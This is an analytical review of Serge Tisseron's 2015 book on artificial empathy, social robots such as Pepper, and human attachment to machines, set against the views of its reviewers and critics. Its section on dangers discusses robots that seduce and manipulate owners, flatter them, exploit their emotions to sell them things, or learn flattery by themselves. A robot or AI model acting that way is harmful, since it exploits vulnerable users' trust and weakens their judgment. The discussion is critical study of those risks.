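# Serge Tisseron's "Le jour où mon robot m'aimera" (2015): artificial empathy and attachment to machines

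## What is the book, and how was it received in France?

*Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* (2015), "The day my robot will love me", is a book of about 200 pages by the French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst Serge Tisseron. The Paris publisher Albin Michel published it with the subtitle *Vers l'empathie artificielle*, "Towards artificial empathy". It is about social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Artificial empathy is a robot's programmed ability to detect a person's emotions and respond with fitting signs of emotion, without feeling any. Tisseron wanted to know why people so readily mistake those signs for real emotion, and what manufacturers might do with customers who make that mistake.

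The title describes the mistake of believing that a robot loves you. In an interview with Université Paris Diderot, where he was an associate researcher, Tisseron explained that people who live with robots will have to keep in mind both that the machine seems to resemble them and that they can disconnect it like any other device. Someone who comes to believe that a robot loves them has forgotten the second idea and entirely accepted the illusion.

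### Images, objects and empathy

Tisseron, born in 1948, had an unusual career before he turned to robots. According to ActuIA's *Serge Tisseron*, a short biography on a French AI news site, in 1975 he wrote the first thesis in comic-strip form, and in 1983 he uncovered a family secret of Hergé, the creator of Tintin, just by reading the Tintin albums. Parents in France are more likely to know him for "3-6-9-12", the guidelines on children and screens he devised in 2007. He also designed a theatre game that schools use to develop pupils' empathy.

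In 2013 Tisseron founded the Institut pour l'Étude de la Relation Homme-Robot (IERHR). Nonfiction's author profile *Frédéric Tordo* names Tordo, a psychologist whose thesis Tisseron had supervised, as co-founder. The institute's statement of purpose, as the directory Kananas reproduces it, defines robots broadly enough to include "immaterial" systems such as software bots, but the book focuses mostly on physical robots.

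The book's plan follows from Tisseron's earlier work. Hélène Papadoudi-Ros's (2018) review in *Questions de communication* presents it as the continuation of two of his books, one on the virtual (2008) and one on empathy (2010). Tisseron had also written on images. According to the publisher's description of his *Psychanalyse de l'image*, he sees images as signs, but also as spaces that contain us and set off physical and mental changes.

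In an interview with Le Quotidien du médecin, a newspaper for doctors, Tisseron explained how these subjects are connected. He said people normally keep three kinds of relation apart. They use objects and throw them away. They look at images, which represent something that exists, once existed or never did. They communicate through intonation and facial expression only with other people. A humanoid robot mixes all three, because its owner can do what he likes with it, make it look like a dream creature or a dead relative, and talk to it as he would to a person. Jean-François Vernay's review *Il giorno in cui il mio robot mi amerà* (2022), which circulates in Italian translation, quotes the book's closing pages (pp. 179–182), which make the same point and trace the fascination of robots to a wish to find in one place what people have always had to seek separately.

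### The robots of the time

The robot Pepper prompted the book. The Japanese telecommunications group SoftBank and Aldebaran, a French robot maker in which it held 78.5 per cent, announced Pepper in June 2014 as the first personal robot able to read emotions (SoftBank, 2014). Pepper stood 121 centimetres tall and rolled on a wheeled base. Its software estimated a person's mood from facial expressions and tone of voice. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, said his company would give a robot a heart for the first time in history (Domain-b, *‘Terminator’ next?*, 2014). Tisseron cites this claim at the start of his book (p. 11, according to Vernay).

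A year later, when sales opened, SoftBank (2015) announced that Pepper could read emotions and had now "evolved to have emotions" as well. According to the company, cameras, touch sensors and an accelerometer fed an "endocrine-type multi-layer neural network", which engineers had modelled on the release of hormones in response to stimuli. The resulting state changed what Pepper said and did, and a display showed it in colours and movement. Praise put the robot in a "happy" state, and dimmed lights put it in a "scared" one. The mechanism as described does not require Pepper to feel anything, since a sensor reading alters an internal variable and the variable alters the behaviour.

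The base price was 198,000 yen (about $1,600), but with the service plan and insurance, a buyer would pay nearly 1.1 million yen over three years. SoftBank (2015) reported in July that the first 1,000 units had sold in one minute.

For the Associated Press report *Emotional robot set for sale in Japan next year*, Yuri Kageyama (2014) watched Pepper in a Tokyo shop the day after its launch. Its speech recognition was slow to start. The robot asked questions and moved to the next topic without waiting for an answer. When someone shouted at it to test its grasp of emotion, it replied, "You look like an honest person."

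SoftBank then spent a year on the software, and Kageyama (2015), in *Softbank's childlike robot with 'heart' set to go on sale*, found the conversation at the next presentation realistic. But this was a stage show with an actor, and the two replies Kageyama quotes, "Please say more" and "Really?", would fit almost any sentence. Pepper's grip was too weak to fetch its owner a beer. It could remember faces, and, more important for Tisseron's purposes, its makers had programmed it to record moments when it sensed strong emotion. Son imagined families replaying the footage at weddings, and promised that SoftBank had dealt with the privacy concerns.

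Nao was Aldebaran's earlier, smaller humanoid robot. According to SoftBank's launch announcement, laboratories and schools in 70 countries were using more than 5,000 Naos for research and education by June 2014.

Tisseron's third example was Feelix Growing, a research project run by a European consortium under Lola Cañamero, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire. CORDIS's *EU project to develop emotionally aware robots*, a notice from the European Union's research information service, gives its budget as €2.5 million and its end date as May 2010. The researchers used cameras, sensors and artificial neural networks so that a robot could learn from experience how to respond to a particular person, for instance whether to comfort someone in tears or leave them alone. Reading faces proved very hard. Cañamero explained that it required stable light and marks around the person's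 mouth and eyes. The finished prototypes therefore relied on the body. *Robots that develop emotions in interaction with humans*, a University of Hertfordshire release (2010), describes machines that attached themselves to a preferred caregiver and showed distress through posture and movement when that person failed to comfort them.

Tisseron attacks the project for the slogan "emotional robot has empathy". In Papadoudi-Ros's quotation, he calls it not just a lie but "a poison" that encourages people to confuse human and machine (p. 161). The attribution is doubtful. The phrase is the headline of an article about the project, The Future of Things' *Emotional Robot Has Empathy*, and it does not appear in the CORDIS notice, the Hertfordshire release or the project description, CORDIS's *Robots in touch with your emotions*. That description states that the robots would give people the impression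 of being understood "even though they cannot feel themselves", which is very nearly Tisseron's own position. Still, the Hertfordshire release does refer to robots "capable of developing emotions", and SoftBank's advertising went at least as far, so his complaint about the field's language stands even if he attributed the slogan to the wrong source.

Tisseron's own term, "artificial empathy", has also had critics. Laurence Devillers, a French computer scientist who works on emotion in speech, published a book on robots in 2017. A review of it, *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité* (2018), states flatly that a social robot has no artificial empathy, because it is simulating when it says "I love you". The disagreement is mostly about words. Tisseron also holds that the robot simulates, and in the *Quotidien* interview he objects to roboticists who speak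 of a robot's "empathy" or "emotions" without qualification. He uses "artificial empathy" as the name for the simulation, while Devillers, according to the review, thinks even that term attributes too much to the robot.

### The argument and the eight parts

Tisseron writes that American philosophers ask whether robots will one day have "real intelligence" or "real emotions" (p. 65), whereas he asks why people are so quick to attribute these to robots. His thesis, as Papadoudi-Ros sets it out, starts from a general human tendency to credit our surroundings with intentions, emotions and even thoughts (p. 95). Machines designed to adapt to our slightest wishes will be able to exploit that tendency, and will have unprecedented power to seduce and so manipulate us (p. 13). They will also be permanently connected, so programmers and maintenance services will learn a great deal about each user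 (p. 33). A person used to such a companion may come to prefer robots to people, or to treat people like robots (p. 59). Tisseron still wants robots built, but he wants "humanising robots" that help people develop and connect with each other, while the industry is content with robots that merely look human.

Papadoudi-Ros counts eight thematic units, the first two of which examine empathy. Vernay gives more detail on the opening chapter, where Tisseron separates "direct" from "moral" empathy. Direct empathy covers catching another person's emotion, understanding it, and being able to take that person's emotional point of view. Moral empathy is the decision to use these abilities for the sake of living together and not to manipulate others (p. 33). It has to be reciprocal: I grant the other person the same self-esteem, the same capacity to love and be loved, and the same rights as a citizen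 that I claim for myself. This demanding standard explains why Tisseron finds the roboticists' use of the word "empathy" so misleading, since a machine that recognises a sad face has at most made a start on direct empathy.

These early chapters also introduce the "robject", Tisseron's word for a permanently connected thing that is both robot and everyday object (p. 54). He then discusses what kind of thing a robot is and argues against animism, the belief that objects or natural things have a spirit or inner life (pp. 65–79).

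The middle of the book turns from robots to ordinary possessions. Tisseron traces people's attachment to things from the infant's comforter to the goods adults accumulate, drawing on the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott (pp. 80–95). He then distinguishes four functions people give objects: slave, witness to a shared history, accomplice, and partner in emotion (pp. 97–117). The seventh chapter covers images and the long dispute over whether they have powers of their own, including the decree of 787 that an image is only a sign (p. 139). Tisseron then makes a plea for humanising robots (pp. 157–177).

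The order matters to the argument because, before returning to robots, Tisseron tries to show that people treated things and pictures as if they were alive long before anyone built a machine that could reply.

### The reviews

*Le Quotidien du médecin*, a newspaper for doctors, covered the book early, with an interview and a review that both date from 2015, since they place Pepper's 2014 launch in the previous year. In the interview, Tisseron said that Pepper "has no more heart than a washing machine". The interviewer asked whether empathy in a robot was not a good thing and whether medicine did not benefit from robots. Tisseron readily agreed about medicine, accepting surgical robots, automated hospital trolleys and machines that stimulate residents in care homes. He also asked for a public debate about surveillance and manipulation.

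Christian Delahaye's review for Le Quotidien du médecin has the same two halves. It begins with robots as the doctor's best friend, including Nao's work with autistic children, then describes the "dark side" of robots according to Tisseron, at length and with evident sympathy. Delahaye presents Tisseron as less radical than two other figures. He does not condemn technology as such, as the philosopher Jacques Ellul did, or call for a ban on certain robots, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did for killer robots. The review ends with Tisseron's requests for new laws and education, and objects to neither. Delahaye also repeats, without a source, Tisseron's figure from the interview that 22 million people in France live alone. That would be about one inhabitant in three, including children, and Delahaye should have checked it.

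*Psychologies Magazine*, a popular monthly, ran a short notice of the book in October 2015. Christilla Pellé-Douël (2015) called it "passionnant" (fascinating) and compared the coming world to *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series in which people live alongside human-looking robots. She saw an "anthropological revolution", whereas Delahaye had focused on the robot as an informer in the home. She stressed Tisseron's double message that we must accept both that we may love and desire robots and that they may cause great dangers.

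Papadoudi-Ros wrote three years later for an academic readership, and hers is the most careful account of the book's contents, though it is nearly all summary. She calls the book a new critical contribution and adds one idea, from a 1985 conference paper on new technologies by Jean-Jacques Simard. Simard argued that technologies speed a society towards where its dominant social model is already heading. Papadoudi-Ros uses this to support Tisseron, but it could also be used against him, because if loneliness and commerce are already pushing people towards compliant companions, better-designed robots may not change much.

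Vernay, a literary scholar, raises two objections. One concerns Tisseron's view that empathy includes reciprocity, meaning that I let the other put himself in my place and trust him to show me things about myself. Vernay asks how an object with no subjectivity could put itself in anyone's place, and concludes that the idea of an empathetic robot is a dead end. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks robots have empathy, but Tisseron doesn't think they do.

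More sharply, Vernay observes that Tisseron warns against anthropomorphism (attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human) but does a little of it himself when he matches the four functions of robots to four basic human desires (p. 119). This criticism is only partly fair, because listing what people want from their machines doesn't imply that the machines want anything. But "accomplice" and "partner" are words for people, and since Tisseron objects to "empathy" in a sales brochure, readers might expect him to explain why his own vocabulary is safer.

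Delahaye, Pellé-Douël, Papadoudi-Ros and Vernay mostly retold the book and passed on what they took as a timely warning from a well-known psychiatrist. None of them asked how well Pepper worked, although Kageyama's reports were available, or whether owners of such robots had grown attached to them. They also didn't check where the Feelix slogan came from.

The book added to Tisseron's public standing as an authority on technology. In *Serge Tisseron*, a profile for *TéléObs*, Manenti (2016) introduced him as the book's author and a member of the Académie des technologies, which had elected him that March. The lawyer Alain Bensoussan (2019) also cited the book in an article that calls for giving robots their own rights and obligations.

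## Why do people credit robots with feelings?

Tisseron starts from the idea that people relate to a humanoid robot as a mix of object, image and person. In Papadoudi-Ros's account of the book's argument, people already bring certain wishes to their possessions and pictures, and will bring the same wishes to robots.

### Objects

Tisseron writes that in the West attachment to objects is "un impensé" (p. 80), something people live with but don't think about, while in Japan it takes recognised and ritual forms, such as temple services for worn-out sewing needles. In a short interview for Université Paris Cité, he says that Westerners, having given up this kind of reflection, react to robots by instinct, with attack, flight or seduction. This contrast is hard to reconcile with his main example, Pepper, a robot made for Japanese homes. If ritual protected people from confusion, Japan would be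 the last place to worry about.

Tisseron's use of Winnicott is more convincing. In the early 1950s Winnicott gave the name "transitional object" to the blanket or soft toy that a baby adopts. The baby treats it as neither part of itself nor quite part of the outside world, and sensible parents don't ask which it is. Tisseron follows this attachment through life. The blanket or toy reduces the infant's anxiety (p. 84), adolescents have "mirror objects" (p. 87), and adults accumulate things that show where they belong and support their self-esteem (pp. 90–91). He wants a theory of attachment to everyday objects because they contribute to our "psychic stability" (p. 95). It follows that a person who grows fond of a robot is continuing something he has done with objects since infancy, and is neither ill nor stupid.

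Tisseron says we give objects four roles, and ordinary possessions easily fill three of them. A car follows its driver's commands (slave), an old coat has been with its owner through many winters (witness), and a locked diary helps keep a secret (accomplice). The fourth role, partner in emotion, implies reciprocity (pp. 116–117). A coat's owner has to imagine the coat's emotional response, but programmers can make a robot respond.

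### Images

Tisseron writes that for a long time people credited objects and images with the same powers as human beings, and it was not absurd to speak to them (p. 136). The dispute over these powers peaked in the eighth century, when Byzantine emperors banned icons and their defenders fought back. The church council of 787 declared that an image was only a sign and condemned the belief that images have a spirit as idolatry. The belief survived, and Protestants later attacked it too. Tisseron sees the same ambivalence in the question of whether robots really contain the emotions they display (p. 138).

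The council of 787 also restored the icons. It let believers kiss them and light candles before them, reasoning that the honour passed to the saint depicted. Papadoudi-Ros does not mention this part of the decision, but it suits Tisseron's argument well because the bishops approved of affectionate behaviour towards an object while denying that anyone was inside it.

Tisseron then names three powers that people seek in images: to contain us, to transform us and to signify. The first two come from his earlier work, which the article *Imagens que contêm e transformam* summarises. For a baby, an image is a psychic envelope that holds it. Later, a person can change his own inner world by making images. To signify is to stand for something else. Tisseron expects robots to contain us more than images do and to transform us in more varied ways, but to have the same power to signify (pp. 145–147).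 He adds that robots may serve "extimité" (p. 155), his word for the wish to show others parts of one's private life to learn what those parts are worth.

### A widower and his robot

A talking robot could be slave, witness, accomplice and partner in a single day to a widower of eighty who lives alone with it. It is a slave when it turns on the lights and reminds him of his pills, and a witness because it was in the flat during his wife's last illness. It becomes an accomplice when he tells it that he skips the walks his daughter insists on, and a partner when his voice drops and it lowers its own and asks what is wrong.

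The robot is also an image, because he has given it his wife's voice. The voice surrounds him in the flat and stands for her. He has started shaving again because the robot will greet him at breakfast. Finally, he talks to it with the pauses, glances and changes of tone that he would use with a neighbour.

Each of these relations normally has its own check on illusion. People don't expect a lamp to care about them, a photograph doesn't answer, and a neighbour may be busy or take offence. On the best reading, the mixture should matter because the robot removes all three checks. It asks how its owner slept, replies when spoken to and always has time. Delahaye's review, *Le cri d’alarme d’un psychanalyste* in Le Quotidien du Médecin, finds the role of partner especially worrying, because the machine can be made to resemble someone its owner has lost.

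Resemblance to humans can also put people off. *La relation empathique homme/robot* (2021), a philosophical article, argues that people easily form a good relationship with robots that look no more human than a child's comforter, but that a robot that looks too much like us may repel them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori called this drop in sympathy the "uncanny valley". The widower might be comforted by a robot with his wife's voice but repelled by one that also had her face.

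### The double posture

In his interview at Paris Diderot, Tisseron uses the term "double posture" for feeling the resemblance while remembering that the robot can be switched off. The widower holds this posture when he says goodnight to the robot and then switches it off. He loses it if he keeps the robot running all night because he thinks switching it off would be unkind. He then believes that the robot has feelings he could hurt, which is the situation in the book's title. Tisseron's remedy is to learn to "think opposites together".

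Tisseron has not always been so welcoming towards this mixed state. In a newspaper column, *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* (2018), he warned of a "fatal inclination" in which people know that a machine has no emotions but can't help behaving as if it did, or even believing it does. He called this cognitive dissonance. Apart from the belief, though, it is very close to the double posture he had recommended. He needs to distinguish people who play along from people who can't stop, but he doesn't. Leon Festinger, the psychologist who coined the term "cognitive dissonance", used it to mean the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people try to relieve, often by changing one of them. If that happens with robots, the double posture will tend to break down on its own.

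The philosopher Manuel Rebuschi offers a more stable version in *Drôles d'objets ou drôles d'interactions ?* (2021), starting from two theories of pictures. Ernst Gombrich thought that we alternate between seeing a painted canvas and seeing a landscape, while Richard Wollheim thought that we see both at once. Rebuschi sides with Wollheim and extends the idea to robots. A person truly sees a motorised object and, in make-believe, sees the being that animates it. He "sees double" and also "acts double", like a video game player who presses a button and, in the game, kills a monster. He doesn't have to give up any belief, because he is no more contradicting himself than a spectator at a play is.

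Rebuschi points out that a robot is a kind of fiction harder to ignore than a novel. A reader can set the story aside and look for misprints, but a robot acts in our surroundings and addresses us, so we have to respond somehow. In a shorter version of the paper, Rebuschi draws the same contrast with a child's soft toy. The child freely makes the toy into a companion, whereas the robot's behaviour forces us to treat it as one. This can blur the line between make-believe and sincerity, which gives Tisseron a better reason for concern than dissonance does.

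Tisseron objects that animism gives human beings no special essence among the things of nature, so improving them becomes a job for technology instead of education (p. 75). He expects people to ask why they should learn values if engineers can install them (p. 76). This argument is about the consequences of animism and doesn't show that robot users are animists. Rebuschi thinks they mostly aren't, because a believer sees the fetish and the god present in it as one thing, whereas a robot's user sees two.

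### ELIZA and the mine-clearing machines

The mixture of object, image and partner may not explain why people credit robots with feelings, because the oldest case suggests that the effect isn't weak where the mixture is missing. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned them into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so a user who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue her conversation with it in private.

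She did not own ELIZA, and it had no face for her to shape. Typed conversation was enough, even without the intonation and facial expressions that Tisseron treats as the mark of communication between people.

Tisseron gave the opposite example in a 2020 podcast debate with Laurence Devillers. (The transcript, April's *Le robot, mon ami ?* (2018), is dated July 2018, but the speakers discuss the Covid lockdown.) American commanders had found that some soldiers in charge of mine-clearing robots became depressed when the machine was damaged. Some asked for military honours when it was destroyed, and some insisted on having it repaired so that they would get back the one with the same serial number. Devillers objected that these were remote-controlled devices, not robots. Tisseron accepted the correction, which strengthens his example because the machine was a box on tracks with an arm and a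 camera, and had no voice.

Conversation alone can produce the effect, and shared history with an object can produce a good part of it, so the triad isn't a necessary condition. A machine that combines all three relations may still affect people more strongly than one that offers a single relation, but Tisseron assumes this without demonstrating it. A researcher could test it by giving people the same talking software with and without a body, and with and without a say in how it looks.

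### What can be measured

Psychologists have a rival account that makes such tests easier to design. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published their three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007, and Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues call it the most influential on the subject in *Anthropomorphisme*. The first factor is cognitive. When something is ambiguous or surprising, we interpret it using the knowledge that comes to mind most easily, which is our knowledge of human beings. We do this more if the thing looks or acts human. The second factor is the wish to understand, predict and control our surroundings, and the third is the need for social connection. These last two are motives, which grow stronger when unmet and fade once satisfied.

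Two older theories each explain part of this. David Hume thought we explain the unknown by the model we know best, ourselves, but that doesn't explain why people talk to a car they have driven for years. Sigmund Freud thought we humanise the world to make it less frightening, but then it is odd that people also imagined demons. According to Nahon and colleagues, the need for connection is the main new idea in the three-factor theory, and it explains a good deal about artificial intelligence.

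The theory predicts who will anthropomorphise and when. The widower should do it more than his married neighbour, and less in a week when his daughter visits. People should also anthropomorphise an unpredictable robot more than a predictable one. Tisseron's "general tendency" (p. 95) makes no such predictions, because everyone has it all the time. It is also hard to think of an observation that would show that a man did not seek containment in his robot.

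The three factors explain why a lonely or puzzled person attributes a mind to a machine, but not why a soldier wants his own broken machine back when the army could issue a new one. Explaining that requires the idea of the machine as a witness to a shared history. The psychoanalytic account is good at explaining what a particular object means to a particular person, but it is a poor guide to how common such attachments are.

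Tisseron did try to make his ideas measurable. Tisseron, Tordo and Baddoura (2014), in *Testing Empathy with Robots*, a paper in the journal's 2015 volume, proposed a model of the empathy people have towards robots. (This is separate from artificial empathy, which runs from the machine to the person.) It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it means with a robot |
|---|---|
| Auto-empathy | I extend to the robot the empathy I have for myself |
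| Direct empathy | I attribute thoughts, emotions or possible actions to it, on my own model |
| Reciprocal empathy | I think it can identify with me and guess what I feel or think |
| Intersubjective empathy | I think it can tell me things about myself that I don't know |

Each dimension has four components (action, emotion, cognition and assistance), which gives the sixteen items. Reciprocal empathy of emotion, for example, would be the widower's belief that the robot feels what he feels. The hypothesis was that auto-empathy would be missing or incomplete with robots, because a robot follows its own program, whereas a player sees his own actions in the avatar he steers. If so, the four auto-empathy items, a quarter of the grid, may not apply to robots.

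The paper does not test the model. The authors planned to validate a questionnaire by July 2014, but the version accepted by the journal that October still describes every result as yet to come. The paper relies on other people's experiments. In one, researchers scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched films of a human or a dinosaur-shaped robot receiving affection or abuse. The human and robot films produced similar activity in regions involved in emotion, but the response was stronger when the victim was human. This fits the idea of emotional empathy with robots, though the experiment can't separate the four dimensions.

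The model did find some use in Nancy, where a research group has studied reactions to a robotic lamp since 2015. *Drôle de Lampe !* (Burté and Bailly, 2022), a student project, took its definition of empathy from the model. The students asked pairs of people to play with the lamp and agree on what animated it, and kept eight sessions for analysis, four in cafés and four at the university. Eight sessions are far too few to validate sixteen items, and the previous year's project had failed to confirm its hypotheses, partly for lack of participants. In an earlier experiment by the group, people agreed on what the lamp was expressing only when a movement suggested surprise. When the students first set the lamp up at a university open day with no instructions, visitors mostly walked past. People may readily attribute feelings to a machine once someone has asked them to engage with it, but they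 don't attribute feelings to everything that moves.

The wider field has measurement problems too. The RoPE questionnaire is meant to measure how much empathy people perceive in a robot, which is close to Tisseron's reciprocal dimension. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024) rates it at 38 per cent against a checklist of good practice for building such scales.

### Is artificial empathy a sham?

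Tisseron argues against taking the robot's empathy seriously because empathy, as he says in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le psychiatre Serge Tisseron lance l’alerte contre les robots*, fundamentally means accepting the other's freedom. The widower's neighbour can decline to be cheered up, or get tired of him, and as friends they both put up with this. A robot has no freedom for its owner to accept, since the owner can turn it from sports coach to accountant to sexual partner in one click. Tisseron told the newspaper that robots will "always" be machines for simulating, though in the Paris Diderot interview he said only that they would remain so for a long time yet.

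Devillers reaches the same conclusion from engineering. In the April transcript, she says that conversational agents don't converse, understand nothing we say, have no emotions and only imitate what people have given them. Even humanlike robots lack the flesh and viscera they would need to feel.

The strongest opposition comes from the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, whose *Vivre avec les robots* (2016), like Tisseron's book, has "artificial empathy" in its subtitle. *Living with Robots, Essay about Artificial Empathy*, a review by Paré (2016), describes their project as one of co-evolution between people and robots, from which new forms of social life arise. Dumouchel and Damiano argue that emotion is a way in which agents coordinate. Each responds to the other's expressions, and between them they settle what each is disposed to do next. My anger and your alarm, for example,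 shape each other. They therefore reject the usual view, shared by Tisseron and Devillers, that an emotion is a private event inside a person, which facial expressions show truly or falsely. That view makes a robot's smile false because there is nothing behind it, but Dumouchel and Damiano think it is wrong about people as well. They conclude that a robot that can join in this mutual adjustment is taking part in an emotional exchange, and that calling its empathy a sham misunderstands what emotion is.

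This view has the advantage of replacing a question about hidden inner states with one that researchers can answer by observation. It also explains why people feel that something is going on between them and a machine, since on this account something is. Existing robots can still fall short by this standard. The Pepper that changed the subject without waiting for an answer was bad at coordination, whether or not it felt anything.

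But coordination leaves out the pain of sadness. When the widower's voice drops and the robot lowers its own, they have adjusted to each other, but only the widower is grieving. Dumouchel and Damiano can reply that the adjustment is what helps him, and they may be right. Tisseron would say that a friend's sympathy is worth having because the friend could have withheld it. The philosophical dispute is over whether empathy requires someone who feels and is free to refuse, or only a partner who responds well. No experiment on Pepper would settle it, because the two sides could agree on everything Pepper does.

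Tisseron and Devillers also disagree about whether knowing that a robot simulates feelings protects people. Devillers said in 2020 that she had seen little confusion among the many older and disabled people she had worked with. They willingly projected feelings onto machines, she said, as a child does with a teddy bear or a man with his car. Tisseron replied that people sort the things around them in two ways. They judge whether a thing has goals of its own, and here they aren't fooled. They also decide, quickly and intuitively, whether to include it among those they relate to. They can include a talking machine without mistaking it for a living being. In a note he added to the transcript, Tisseron said the danger is that people will then feel as familiar with it as with their family and stop being critical.

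This position is better than the one in the book's title because it no longer requires anyone to believe that a robot loves them. Devillers's observation, even if correct, doesn't refute it, since a person can correctly describe what a robot is and still do what it suggests. Her confidence also depended partly on the machines of 2020, which she said people could learn to expose by getting them to say something absurd.

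## What dangers does the book see, and what does it propose?

In a passage that Delahaye quotes in his review for Le Quotidien du médecin, Tisseron says the danger comes from underestimating what a robot's programmers and maintenance services will learn about its owner, and how they might use it. He says it doesn't come from treating a one-sided relationship as mutual, which is the illusion that the book's title describes.

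### Seduction and surveillance

The first danger, in a passage Papadoudi-Ros quotes, is that robots will seduce and "therefore" manipulate us (p. 13). The "therefore" makes sense because a machine has to detect a wish before it can satisfy it, and anyone who knows a person's wishes can use them to steer that person. Delahaye gives mundane examples: a robot's health tips can turn into orders, a male voice makes it sound competent, and a small chin makes people more willing to consider its opinion.

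In his interview with Université Paris Diderot, Tisseron adds that a robot that cooks with its owner and reminds him of his pills will also be an excellent way to sell him things. The widower's robot, which lowers its voice when he is sad, could also work out when he is most likely to buy.

The second danger is that robots presented as "super-servants" will also be "super-informers" (p. 55). Tisseron explains that a robot can't process everything it records, so it sends the data to remote servers, which send back solutions that every robot of the same model can use. Repairs and learning both depend on this traffic, so a manufacturer can end up with a record of its customers' private lives without doing anything underhand. Tisseron asks what controls and professional ethics will bind the teams who remotely monitor robots and their users' health (p. 57). He told Le Quotidien du médecin that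 a political regime could also use the data against people's freedoms.

In his 2018 newspaper column, Tisseron gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used data from tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. The scandal is good evidence that companies can gather intimate data on that scale, but weaker evidence that they can manipulate people with it, because nobody has shown that the advertisements changed many votes.

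### Care that makes people passive

Tisseron also warns of assistance robots that "infantilise people" and treat them as passive recipients of care and services (p. 185). He still approves of robots in surgery and care homes, and in the *Quotidien* interview he even accepts humanoid robots that meet patients in hospital corridors and ask how they are.

The same machine could do either kind of work. A robot that gets the widower to cook his own lunch helps him keep that ability, but he may lose it if the robot orders lunch because that is quicker. In his column, Tisseron proposes that robots replace people only in tasks that involve no dealings with other people, especially dangerous, dirty and repetitive ones. Wherever there is a relationship, the robot should help a professional do the job better. By this rule, the robot in the corridor is acceptable if a nurse still comes round, but not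 if the hospital has cut the nurse's visits because of it.

### Preferring robots, then treating people like them

The book names the last two dangers together (p. 59), and Tisseron explained more fully in later interviews and in the column how one leads to the other. A robot is always attentive and eager and never talks about itself, so its owner grows attached to it and may become dependent on it. Used to a predictable companion, the owner then becomes less tolerant of how unpredictable people are, and finally expects them to be as available and reliable as the machine.

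Tisseron put the last step most bluntly in an October 2016 interview with *Le Monde*, which the bioethics news site Gènéthique summarised: "People will end up asking other humans to behave like robots". He thought that this could destroy spontaneity, fantasy and "creative disorder", and that simulation, now considered a fault, would become a virtue. He also said that a robot will always agree with its owner and flatter him, and that because it can't detect shame, it will keep him from feeling ashamed when he behaves badly.

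Part of this argument follows from Tisseron's definition of empathy. If empathy means accepting another person's freedom, then a machine with no freedom can't give its owner any practice in it, however the owner behaves. But it doesn't follow that owners will lose an ability they already have, since they still deal with other people for much of the day.

The other steps in the argument are empirical claims, which the book doesn't prove. It forecast that machines would adapt to their users' every wish, but in 2015 the robot Pepper was far from doing so. There is some evidence that people become attached to machines, including the soldiers who wanted their own mine-clearing robot back, but striking cases don't show how common such attachment is.

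The loss of tolerance is the weakest step in the argument. People can apply different standards to different companions: dogs greet their owners with delight every evening, but few owners expect the same of their husbands or wives. A robot might even make the widower more patient with his daughter, because he would no longer need her to relieve all his loneliness.

The final step also requires somebody who has to comply. A customer can demand unfailing cheerfulness from a call-centre worker, whose employer may already have supplied a script, but the widower's daughter can tell him to stop. A man who prefers robots because people are unpredictable hasn't confused robots with people. He may withdraw from people and ask nothing of them, so the fourth danger can occur without the fifth.

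Each uncertain step makes this chain of events less likely. If half of all owners grew attached, half of those lost patience with people, and half of those started demanding that people behave like robots, one owner in eight would reach the last step. Gènéthique reports that about 7,000 individuals bought a Pepper in its first fifteen months on sale, so fewer than 900 of them would get that far. The same proportion of a mass product's users would be a serious social problem, so the argument depends on rates that Tisseron doesn't supply.

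These questions were still open nine years later. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of France's national research centre, the CNRS, accepted that attachment to social robots can bring benefits but worried about emotional dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people. It called for large, long-term studies of the effects.

### Why Tisseron blames the makers

Tisseron writes that the problem with artificial intelligence may lie less in its powers than in the "moral software" installed in it, "in other words in the programmers' choices" (p. 33). This fits his view that robots only simulate. A machine with no desires can't manipulate anyone for its own ends, so if it manipulates people, it does so for someone else's benefit. He told Université Paris Cité that robots have no emotions but their makers have "a formidable desire for power".

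His own account of the industry doesn't depend on that desire. In the Paris Diderot interview, he says manufacturers can program a robot to be its owner's favourite companion or to bring its owner together with other people. He expects them to choose the first because it sells better, and an ordinary wish to make money is enough to explain that choice. "Programmers" also seems to be the wrong word, since managers usually decide what a product is for.

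Machines that learn from their users pose a harder problem. If the widower responds warmly to flattery, his robot may learn to flatter him even though nobody at the company decided it should. The company would still be responsible for building a machine that learns this way, but a regulator who looked only for bad intentions would find none.

### The remedies

Most of Tisseron's design rules appear on pages 39 to 41. He would limit the forms of attachment to robots and the degree of reciprocity with them, and forbid robots to look like humans, children or animals. Robots should have less personality, seem more like tools and not be too independent. The user should remain "master" of switching them on and off.

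Other proposals would need new laws. Delahaye reports that Tisseron wants legal protection of personal identity and a "right to the silence of chips", which would let people stop connected devices from transmitting. Tisseron also suggested to Université Paris Cité that advertisements presenting robots as having emotions be banned, and that robots have transparent casings to remind people that there is a machine inside. He and his colleagues were trying to develop a test to identify the people best suited to using robots, because someone with too much empathy for a machine finds it hard to give it orders or replace it.

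He wants children to learn about robots early. In a 2018 column, he proposes that primary schools teach programming and have pupils assemble robots and take them apart. A child who has removed a robot's battery and watched it stop has good reason to doubt that it was enjoying the game. He has also called for a public debate, and says that without it we will have to live in the world that programmers are already imagining for us.

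Tisseron's positive proposal is the "humanising robot", which would search the web for neighbours who share its owner's interests, remind him of his relatives' birthdays and help him choose their presents. The idea is attractive and gives manufacturers a goal besides pleasing the customer. But such a robot would need to know about its owner's interests and family, and the neighbours would have to disclose their interests too. It might therefore pass on even more personal information than a robot that only played cards with him. The right to silence is most necessary for the robots Tisseron likes best, but they would work less well whenever someone used it.

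Tisseron counts on buyers to refuse companion robots and so push manufacturers to make sociable ones instead. That is optimistic, given his own argument that a companion robot is more gratifying than a human being. Rules on design and advertising look more promising because they don't depend on the willpower of the people he thinks are at risk.

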